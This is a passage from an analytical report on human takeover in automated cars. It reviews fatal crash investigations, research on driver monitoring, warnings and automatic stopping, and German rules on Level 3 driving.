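After a fatal crash, investigators can often use data from the car's computers to reconstruct the last few seconds in detail. One of the crashes described here involved a test vehicle with a paid operator, and the others involved Level 2 cars, so the person at the wheel always had a duty to watch the road. None involved a customer using a Level 3 car. The crashes still matter for Level 3 because they show what can happen when an automated system meets a situation it cannot handle and the person meant to take over has stopped paying attention.

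Much of the evidence comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not assign legal blame.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Uber required the operator to monitor the road and keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal.

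The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
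| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

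By the time the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, only very hard braking could have prevented the collision. Uber had programmed the car to hold back such braking for one second, because a false alarm could make it brake violently. The operator was supposed to deal with any real danger, but the car did not alert her when this delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the system was programmed to brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision. It no longer would, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

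Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its standard system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

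Six seconds before the impact, the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving during the trip looking down there. Her account with a video service was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time.

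The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would probably have had two to four seconds to start braking, enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors seldom checked video from the operator-facing cameras.

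Nineteen minutes before the crash, the same operator had responded well to a takeover request, taking control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. The NTSB does not say where she was looking at the time, and one takeover proves little, but it fits DEKRA's finding that drivers respond far better to requests than to failures that come without warning.

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reports. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, classes the car as Level 3 and asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The question is reasonable for a user who is allowed to read while the car drives, but this operator's job was to watch the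 road, so her position was much closer to that of a Level 2 driver.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history, allow for people crossing anywhere and brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The company ran this test itself and already knew what the software had to detect, but the result suggests that better software could have prevented the crash without the operator's help.

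### A motorway barrier in Mountain View

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X was travelling on a motorway in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. As the car approached an exit on the left, it moved out of its lane into the paved triangle between the motorway and the exit ramp. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h), and the driver died.

The NTSB's June 2018 preliminary report covers the last eight seconds before the crash. The Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph when it began to steer left. Four seconds before impact, it was no longer following a car, and it then sped up from 62 to almost 71 mph, towards the speed the driver had set. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and there was no braking or evasive steering.

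According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car into the triangle because of the system's limitations, and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. The car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. The driver's injuries were worse because an earlier crash had flattened the cushion in front of the barrier and nobody had repaired it.

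A week after the crash, Tesla said in a statement that the driver had received several warnings to hold the wheel earlier in the drive, and that he had had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view of the barrier. This is a fair point about a Level 2 driver's duty, but it also means that neither the driver nor the automation responded during the five seconds or so that the car was heading for a visible concrete barrier.

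The driver's family said he had complained that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before. If so, he knew about the fault and had presumably corrected the steering on earlier trips, but he still was not watching the road that morning.

### Two Fords whose drivers seemed attentive

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways. A camera on the steering column checks where they are looking, and the car warns them if they look away from the road for five seconds. Early in 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using the system hit stationary cars at night, eight days apart. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

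In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mach-E travelling at almost 75 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system still classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

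Even a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the five-second timer. A driver could look at a screen for just under five seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds, and look down again without ever triggering a warning. A driver who kept doing this would watch the road about 4% of the time. The San Antonio driver did trigger warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but he only had to glance up to end them.

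In Philadelphia, a Ford Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph (117 km/h) through road works with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). It hit a car whose driver had stopped to help a broken-down vehicle, and the drivers of both stationary vehicles died. The monitoring system recorded with high confidence that the Ford driver's eyes were on the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a photograph taken by the system's camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she had probably been using a phone, and that the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in the same line of sight.

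Neither car braked. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. The owner's manual did not mention this threshold. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but it required the highest confidence to activate, five on a scale from zero to five. In Philadelphia, the combined camera and radar data first showed a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to react in such conditions.

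The driver was therefore the only real safeguard against hitting a stopped car on a fast road at night, and the system meant to ensure that drivers paid attention had rated both drivers attentive.

The NTSB named distraction and overreliance on the automation among the probable causes of both crashes. In San Antonio, the car's inability to detect the Honda contributed. In Philadelphia, alcohol also impaired the driver, cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and Ford's system had let her drive well above the speed limit. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date when Newsday covered the NTSB's findings.

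Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and noted that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. The alcohol matters in the Philadelphia crash because drunk drivers also speed into stopped cars without automation. Police found no signs of intoxication in the San Antonio driver, so his crash is the clearer example of a distracted human fallback.

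### Seconds of warning in China

A driver who responds to a warning may still have too little time to avoid a crash. On the night of 29 March 2025, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, China. Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data three days later. The car's Level 2 system was driving at 116 km/h when it approached road works that closed its side of the motorway and diverted traffic to the other side. The system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. About a second later, the driver took over, steered and pressed the brake pedal roughly a third of the way. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, between two and four seconds after the warning.

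At 116 km/h, a car travels 32 metres each second. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop, the distance the car covers in three seconds at that speed. Even this driver could not have stopped with two seconds' warning, but might have with four seconds and full braking. Xiaomi's figures do not show whether the warning time was closer to two seconds or four, or where the driver was looking.

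The driver reacted faster than the average volunteer given five seconds' notice in Gold and colleagues' simulator experiment. If Xiaomi's timeline is right, the fallback failed mainly because the warning came too late. A Level 3 system would have to detect its limits earlier. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, puts the time needed at "minimum 6 seconds, probably much more" in Claims Journal's *Carmakers Push Toward 'Eyes-Off' Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability*. UN Regulation 157 allows at least ten seconds.

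### The American investigation of Autopilot

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It excluded about half, for instance because another car had hit the Tesla or there was too little information, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

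| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

The last group shows that the mode confusion seen in experiments also occurs in crashes.

NHTSA had enough detail on 109 crashes to estimate how long the hazard was visible. In 59, the driver could have seen it for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. These drivers had more time than the attentive driver in the NTSB's analysis of the Tempe crash. In the other 50 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so inattention may explain less of what happened. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that let them do so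 little. It also found that at least 13 fatal crashes involved foreseeable misuse.

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver. When NHTSA closed its investigation four months later, it immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. It had learned of crashes in updated cars, and it questioned why owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency later counted 20 of these crashes. The update therefore did not end them, but without mileage figures we can't tell whether they became less frequent.

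NHTSA has also been investigating Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving, which is still Level 2. In October 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It wanted to know whether the system could detect when its view was impaired. In October 2025 it opened a second inquiry, into cars that had driven through red lights or into the wrong lane, and asked whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. Both inquiries were still open at the end of 2025.

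More recently, in October 2026, a Tesla killed a pedestrian on a motorway in Vallejo, California, at 2:35 in the morning while travelling at about 70 mph (113 km/h). The driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that the car seems to have braked and steered away before the impact, but that police had not yet verified which system was active. If the driver's account is correct, the system detected the danger but could not avoid it, though an attentive human might also have failed to do so at that hour.

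### Dividing the fault in court

The NTSB can name several causes of a crash without weighing them, but a jury had to assign each party a percentage of the responsibility for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

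In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla appealed, arguing that the driver's negligence, not the car's design, caused the crash, CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports. The company had told the jury that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The crash is a less typical case of failed fallback because he was partly driving the car himself, but the automation was still steering, and a driver who expects the car to handle the driving may be more willing to reach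 for a phone.

Others have supported the appeal on different grounds. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which objects to holding carmakers liable for omitting features that are not industry standard, filed a brief in July and lists the appeal as pending.

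The verdict shows that a court can hold a manufacturer partly liable even when the driver had a clear duty to watch the road and failed to. But it covers one crash under one state's law, and another jury could have divided the fault differently. It doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from Tesla's design.

### What the pattern can prove

In the Tempe, Mountain View, San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, the driving system worked normally until it encountered something it did not identify as a danger. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds or less before impact, or not at all, and the driver was looking at something else. The NTSB had found inattention and overreliance in two earlier crashes, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit a lorry in Williston, Florida, and a fire engine in Culver City, California. In the Xiaomi crash, by contrast, the driver received a warning and acted on it.

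These crashes are not a random sample of automated driving. Investigators usually open a case because somebody has died, and there is usually no investigation when a distracted driver looks up in time to avoid a crash. Even carmakers may not hear of every crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

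Finding distraction in most of the crashes therefore does not show how dangerous it is. Let c be the share of crashes in which the driver was distracted and d the share of all automated driving time in which drivers are distracted. The crash rate while distracted, divided by the crash rate while attentive, is

(c/d) / ((1 − c)/(1 − d))

Suppose that drivers were distracted in 90% of crashes. If drivers are distracted for a third of their driving time, distraction raises the crash rate 18-fold. If they are distracted half the time, the increase is ninefold, and if they are distracted 90% of the time, distraction makes no difference. Crash reports can provide the share of crashes that involved distraction, but the share of driving time spent distracted has to come from recordings of everyday driving. Even together, the two shares give only the ratio between the crash rates with and without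 distraction, not the number of crashes per mile.

The BlueCruise crashes do not show that manual drivers avoid stopped cars and automated cars do not. Just before the San Antonio crash, a woman driving an older Chevrolet without cruise control came upon the same stopped Honda and changed lanes in time. In Philadelphia, the driver of a Hyundai swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. However, anyone who reached the stopped cars before the Fords must have missed them, because otherwise there would have been an earlier crash to investigate.

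There is also evidence of successful fallback. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the company recorded only two earlier incidents, across all its test sites, in which a car hit something while driving itself or just after its operator took over. In one of them, the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and then hit a parked car. The operators must have stepped in many other times, but the NTSB gives no count of successful interventions. Wang and Zhou's recordings show drivers of ordinary cars intervening successfully too. If enough cars relied on a fallback that worked 99 times out of 100, there would still be regular crash reports.

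The reports give good evidence of how the fallback fails. They also show that checks on drivers can fail at the same time as the drivers, as the cameras in both Fords did. Level 3 also relies on such checks, so the same could happen there. A car approved under Regulation 157 should have stopped for the Honda in San Antonio by itself, but if it had failed to detect the Honda, its user would have been no better able to help than the Ford's driver was.

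The manufacturers are right that nearly all of these drivers ignored clear instructions. At Level 2, that is a serious defence, although the NTSB and the Florida jury did not think it excused the design. The same defence would fail in a Level 3 version of the San Antonio crash, because the manufacturer would have told the user that looking at the central screen was allowed.

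## Tests of driver monitoring, better warnings and automatic stopping

The cameras in the two Fords that hit stationary cars classified both drivers as attentive just before impact, so better monitoring is an obvious remedy. Carmakers could also improve the warnings, give slower drivers more time, train people to take over, or make the car stop by itself. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, mostly in simulators.

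### Eyes open but not ready

A camera facing the driver can record gaze, blink rate, head direction and hand activity. Greer, Deo and colleagues trained machine-learning models on gaze and on the position and activity of the hands to estimate how ready a driver was and how long a takeover would take. The models worked with several camera positions, which is useful because car interiors differ.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) describes other sensors that measure the body's responses. A wristband can detect stress or arousal through sweat, which makes skin conduct electricity better. A pulse sensor records the heart rate and how much the time between beats varies. A band across the forehead can use near-infrared light to estimate activity in the front of the brain. Steering and pedal movements also reveal a distracted driver, but a Level 3 user makes none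 until after taking over.

None of these signals measures readiness directly, because someone absorbed in a film also has open eyes and a steady pulse. Even watching the road is weak evidence of readiness, since some drivers in the Swedish test-track experiment hit an obstacle they were looking at. Judging readiness means predicting how well someone will drive in the next few seconds, so researchers look for signals that come before good or bad takeovers.

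The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) describes an attempt to predict drivers' readiness to take over. In a simulated Level 3 car, 32 people with an average age of 26 played Tetris until the car requested a takeover. The researchers gave several machine-learning models the drivers' eye movements, pupil size, skin conductance and heart rate from the moments before each takeover. Recordings of 9 to 14 seconds gave the best predictions, and 11 seconds was the best length. Shorter recordings contain only a few heartbeats, and longer ones probably include too much data that is no longer relevant.

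Skin conductance was the most useful signal, followed by heart rate. This is inconvenient for carmakers because a sensor that has to touch the driver's skin is harder to fit than a camera on the steering column. The researchers also saw great potential in models that learn an individual driver's habits.

Predictions of takeover performance are so far only moderately accurate. The best model in *Predicting takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* combined physiological signals with data on the surroundings, and its predictions matched drivers' own ratings of their performance about 70.2% of the time.

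Suppose that one takeover in ten would go badly and that a model correctly identifies 70% of the bad ones and 70% of the good ones. In 1,000 takeovers, it would flag 70 of the 100 bad ones and miss the other 30, but it would also flag 270 of the 900 good ones. Nearly four in five of its alarms would be false, and users would soon tire of a car that told them to put the phone away at every alarm. Predictions of this quality are better suited to adjusting the timing of takeover requests, because requesting a takeover a few seconds earlier would do little harm when the model was wrong.

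The situation on the road can also matter more than the driver's state. Azimi and colleagues had 38 people take over in a simulator when a pedestrian had walked into the road or a crashed car blocked a lane. Before the request to take over, the participants did nothing, held a conversation or did a memory task. They took about 15 seconds from first using the controls to getting clear of the pedestrian, and 6.5 seconds less with the crashed car. Their earlier activity made no significant difference to this time, and neither the activity nor the hazard significantly changed the rate of skin responses.

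Some of the difference between the hazards comes from the scenarios, because a driver can steer around a wreck but may have to stop for a pedestrian. The measurement also began only when the driver first used the controls, so it left out the seconds when distraction would delay a response most. Neither task required drivers to take their eyes off the road. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a driver's state is unimportant, but it does suggest that a single readiness score is of limited use, since someone may be ready to slow down for road works but not to deal with a pedestrian.

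### Warnings that people feel, hear and smell

*Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015), published by NHTSA, reports three experiments on test tracks. The first tested how 25 people in a Level 2 car responded to warnings while they sent emails and looked things up on a tablet. When a warning light came on and the seat vibrated, they took back control after 1.3 seconds on average. With the light alone they took 4.8 seconds, and some missed the milder, yellow version completely.

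The second experiment, with 56 people, tested prompts to watch the road in a Level 2 car. One group got a prompt after looking away for two seconds, another after seven, and a third got none. The two-second prompts kept people most attentive overall, but people took longer to respond to the prompts over time, averaging 2.4 seconds in the first hour and 3.0 in the third. The researchers also made the car drift out of its lane. Without an alert, 23 of 49 people took over only when the experimenter told them to, compared with 1 of 54 when a warning light and a vibrating seat alerted them as soon as the drift began.

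A Level 3 car cannot use such prompts to keep people watching the road without taking away the freedom it is supposed to offer. It can only make the takeover request itself work better. In the third experiment, 25 people in a simulated Level 3 car could use a tablet as they liked. One kind of request told them to take over now, while the car began to brake. The other had four stages:

1. A tone sounded, and a message with a countdown told the user to prepare.
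2. A voice and a moving picture asked the user to switch the automation off.
3. A repeated tone and an orange display told the user to do so now.
4. The tone became more urgent, the display turned red and the car began to brake.

People retook control 2.3 seconds after the urgent request and 17.0 seconds after the staged request began. Everyone given the staged request had retaken control before its third stage. Blanco and colleagues note that the slower group was following instructions, because the display told them to prepare and showed how much time they had.

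The 17 seconds therefore do not count against staged requests, which suit situations the car can predict, such as a motorway exit or known road works. But people can spend a countdown finishing an email instead of looking at the traffic, and Blanco and colleagues observed that some users put their own task first. A staged request would help more if the early stages got people to look up. UN Regulation 157 partly addresses this by requiring the car to shut off its own screens when the request starts.

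After looking up, drivers still have to find the cars that matter, and those in the British simulator study hardly used their mirrors. The AAA Foundation tested a remedy with 12 people, showing a red box around the side mirror for four seconds when another car was about to enter the blind spot. In one version, the box flashed five times a second, and drivers using it were less likely to collide with a second hazard during the takeover.

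This directly addresses a known weakness, though 12 people are too few to show how large the benefit is. The box also depends on the car's sensors. If a sensor fault caused the takeover request, the box might not appear, and a driver used to seeing it could assume the lane was clear.

A warning scent does not compete for the driver's eyes or ears. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, tested peppermint scent on 18 people in a simulator. The participants first had 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, with nothing to do but watch the road. A few minutes later, a beep signalled them to take over because a stationary car was ahead. An experimenter released the scent at the time of the beep, three seconds before it, or not at all.

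| | Beep only | Scent at the beep | Scent 3 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable trials | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Mean takeover time | 3.78 s | 3.18 s | 2.12 s |
| Collisions | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Trials in which people noticed the scent | – | 8 | 2 |

The early scent seems to have worked best, but people noticed it in only two of the eight trials, so it probably does not explain the faster takeovers. Equipment problems spoiled 21 of the 54 planned trials, and takeover times were missing for some of the rest. Each arrangement was also tested in a different driving scenario, which may have caused the differences. Wang and colleagues call the study exploratory and do not claim that any arrangement was better.

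Overall, 16 of the 33 trials ended in a collision, although there was no other traffic and the participants were not holding phones. Wang and colleagues attribute the collisions to a demanding scenario, so the collision rate is a poor guide to routine handovers. The trials still show that a clear warning cannot make up for too little time to take over.

### Setting the time to suit the driver

A fixed time budget gives a quick driver on an empty road the same notice as a slow driver in heavy traffic. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, proposes predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer, which is the time left once the driver has begun to steer or brake.

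Liang's data come from the simulator experiment on spare capacity described earlier, in which every driver had a seven-second budget. After each takeover, the drivers rated their own ability and the demands of the task from 1 to 5, and spare capacity, c, is the first rating minus the second. On average, the takeover time T in seconds followed the line

T = 3.01 − 0.33c

The buffers were based on how much more or less time the participants said they would have liked. When the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, the method adds 6.35 seconds, because people who took over very quickly tended to feel they had rushed and wanted more time. When it is above three seconds, the method adds 5.30 seconds.

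If a driver on a crowded road rates her ability at 2 and the demands at 4, her spare capacity is −2 and her predicted takeover time is 3.01 + 0.66 = 3.67 seconds. Adding 5.30 seconds gives a budget of 8.97 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car would have to issue the request 249 metres before its limit, instead of 194 metres with the fixed seven seconds.

The method adapts less than its name suggests. Spare capacity can only range from −4 to 4, so predicted takeover times always fall between 1.7 and 4.3 seconds, and the budgets between 8.0 and 9.6 seconds. The ten-second minimum in Regulation 157 is longer than any of these budgets. The budget also drops oddly where the buffer changes. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 gets only 8.4. Liang's concluding chapter puts the change at two seconds, which moves the drop but doesn't remove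 it.

Drivers who need much longer than average have the most to gain from an adaptive time budget, but they are hard to identify in advance. The line fits group averages very well because averaging hides the differences between individuals. Liang's machine-learning model predicted individual takeover times with an average error of 0.94 seconds and explained only about 14% of the variation, even with 13 facts about each driver. The drivers also rated their spare capacity after taking over, whereas a car would have to estimate it beforehand, perhaps from gaze and phone use.

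Liang reports that the adaptive budgets came 13% closer to what drivers wanted than the fixed seven seconds did. But Liang had derived the buffers from the same drivers' answers, and most of the drivers wanted more than seven seconds. A fixed budget of nine seconds might have done about as well and would make a fairer comparison. Nobody has yet driven with the adaptive budget. Liang limits it to events that the car can foresee and leaves sudden dangers to automatic manoeuvres.

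More time is not always better. In Liang's experiment, the benefit levelled off once drivers had five or six seconds. She cites another study in which drivers given nine seconds paid more attention to what they had been doing than those given seven. These results are a reason to fit the time to each driver instead of giving everyone more.

### Training

Telling people what a system cannot do seems to have little effect on its own, as the Swedish test-track experiment showed. Specific instructions and practice look more promising. The Nottingham drivers who were told to check for hazards used their mirrors more. The practised drivers in Gothenburg took over faster than the unpractised ones in San Francisco, although the cars and roads also differed.

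Blanco and colleagues suspect that their training made the first stage of the staged request seem less urgent, because it included a video of all four stages. A carmaker that shows buyers the full sequence should probably also let them practise responding to the first stage.

### Stopping a car whose driver does not respond

If the driver still does nothing, the car has to stop by itself. In *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, Saito, Itoh and Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba in Japan tested a way to combine automatic stopping with a check on whether the driver is awake. They call it dual control because each steering action both protects the car and tests the driver.

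The experiment used a Level 2 system that required drivers to hold the wheel. When the system predicted that the car would leave its lane within a second, it steered just enough to keep the car half a metre inside the line. An alert driver would notice this and steer back to the centre. If the driver did not steer back within ten seconds, the system returned the car to the centre and began to brake gently.

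Twenty students drove for an hour after lunch, in a room at 26 °C, on a straight simulated expressway at 100 km/h. The analysis covers 16 of them. Raters watching their faces judged every one extremely drowsy at some point. The system intervened 129 times to keep the car in its lane, and the car never left the lane. On 30 occasions the driver did not respond and the system started to brake, four times to a complete stop in the lane.

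The system was poor at detecting drowsiness. Only 12 of the 30 braking events involved a driver the raters had judged extremely drowsy, although most of the others involved drivers one level below that. The system also missed 21 of the 33 cases of extreme drowsiness. In most of these, the driver's hand slipped off the wheel, which jerked the car and woke the driver in time to steer. After a driver first became extremely drowsy, the system took from 17 seconds to 13 minutes to start braking.

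Another weakness was that drivers could cancel the stop by pressing the accelerator, which returned the car to 100 km/h. Eight of the 12 braking events with extremely drowsy drivers ended this way, even though the drivers had just failed to respond for ten seconds. The gentle braking of about 1 m/s² made this more likely, because the car needed 28 seconds to stop. A Level 3 car could not use the same steering test, since its user isn't holding the wheel, but its designers must also decide how much evidence the car should require before it cancels a stop.

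The car can stop in its lane or on the shoulder. To stop in its lane, it only has to brake and keep following the lane markings, so it may manage this even when some of its sensors aren't working. However, another vehicle could hit it from behind, especially at night or just after a bend. Pulling over to the shoulder gets the car out of the way, but from the middle lane it must first find a gap in the next lane and then confirm that the shoulder is clear. Saito and colleagues consider stopping in the lane realistic when the car cannot sense its surroundings well enough, but call it a last resort because of the risk of a rear-end collision.

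The earlier model, R = λq, multiplied the rate of events that need the human by the chance that the human fails, and it can include this risk too. If the car stops whenever the driver fails to respond, and m is the chance that such a stop ends in harm, then

R = λqm

Suppose the car requests a takeover once every 100 hours, drivers fail to respond to 3% of requests, and 5% of automatic stops end in harm. In 100,000 hours there would be 1,000 requests, 30 automatic stops and 1.5 harmful events. Without automatic stopping, if every unanswered request ended in harm, there would be 30 harmful events, 20 times as many. These numbers are illustrative, and none of the studies described here measured m on public roads.

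The three factors also affect one another. Heavy rain or a faulty sensor may trigger the request and then make the stop more dangerous, so a value of m measured on a dry test track would be too low. Drivers who learn that the car will stop by itself may be less likely to respond. If the share of unanswered requests rose from 3% to 30%, harmful stops would increase from 1.5 to 15.

### Whether a safe stop makes Level 3 unnecessary

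Critics can use the automatic stop to argue that Level 3 is either unnecessary or unsafe. In their view, a car that can reach safety without the driver is already Level 4 and needs no human fallback, but otherwise safety depends on someone who may be watching a film.

A Level 3 car may stop safely on a quiet road with a wide shoulder but only be able to stop in its lane on a busy motorway. On the motorway, a driver who usually responds can prevent many of the stops that would have ended badly. The argument leaves this out because it assumes that a car either can or cannot stop safely.

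How much the human helps depends on how people drive when they do respond. Some will take over and then crash. If b is the share of requests that end this way, then the rate of harm with a human fallback is λ(qm + b). Without one, the car would have to stop at every request, and the rate would be λm. The human makes the car safer only if

b < m(1 − q)

The table compares the car's stops at their current quality with stops that are ten times safer, assuming that b is 0.5% and the other numbers are the same as in the example above.

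| Harmful events per 1,000 requests | 5% of stops end badly | 0.5% of stops end badly |
|---|---|---|
| With a human fallback: from stops | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| With a human fallback: from bad takeovers | 5 | 5 |
| With a human fallback: total | 6.5 | 5.15 |
| Without a human fallback | 50 | 5 |

In the first case the driver prevents most of the harm, even though 3% of requests go unanswered and some takeovers end in a crash. This is the best answer from defenders of the human fallback, because stopping in a live lane is a poor last resort and is rarely needed when the driver responds 97% of the time.

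In the second case, the human makes the car very slightly more dangerous. A carmaker with such a system should let it stop by itself and make the takeover optional, which is what Level 4 means. A willing driver could still take the wheel when a traffic jam clears, so the trip need not end on the shoulder.

The critics' argument shows that the case for a Level 3 system weakens as its automatic stop improves, but not that every such system is unsafe or unnecessary. To justify relying on a human driver, a carmaker would need to know how often its automatic stops end badly and how often its customers' takeovers do. Simulator studies of a few dozen volunteers cannot provide either figure.

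## How lawmakers and carmakers have dealt with human fallback

A user who takes over too late may crash and may also face legal action. UN Regulation 157 sets out how the car must behave during a takeover request, but national law decides who is legally responsible for the driving. Traffic law long assumed that every moving car had a person in control. According to *Autonomes und automatisiertes Fahren auf der Straße* (2018), a paper by the German parliament's research service, this assumption made Level 3 driving unlawful in Germany, or at least legally doubtful, until reforms in 2016 and 2017. Germany, Britain and the American states have since divided responsibility differently, and they differ most over who is responsible in the seconds between the request and the driver's response.

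### Germany: a driver who may look away

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in June 2017, years before anyone there could buy a Level 3 car. Section 1a(4), as published in Haufe's *§§ 1*, treats anyone who switches on the system and uses it to control the car as the driver, even though that person is not steering. Section 1b allows this driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls.

The driver must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, which is close to SAE International's "receptive". The driver must also take back control *unverzüglich*, or without undue delay, when the system requests it or when the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system properly no longer hold.

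In German law, *unverzüglich* means "without culpable delay", though it is often translated as "immediately". The German federal government uses this definition in its review of the reform, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), and adds that compliance depends on the facts of each case. According to the review, the reform was meant to let drivers look away under these conditions without fearing an accusation of negligence, as they still should if they look away while using an ordinary assistance system.

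The Act does not define the delay in seconds, and it requires only that the car warn the driver with "sufficient" time. In *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) objected that the draft bill defined neither a timely takeover request nor proper use of the system. Regulation 157 later settled part of the first point by making the car wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. But that rule applies to the car and does not give the driver a ten-second legal grace period. A German court could still find that a driver who heard the chime and kept reading for eight seconds had culpably delayed.

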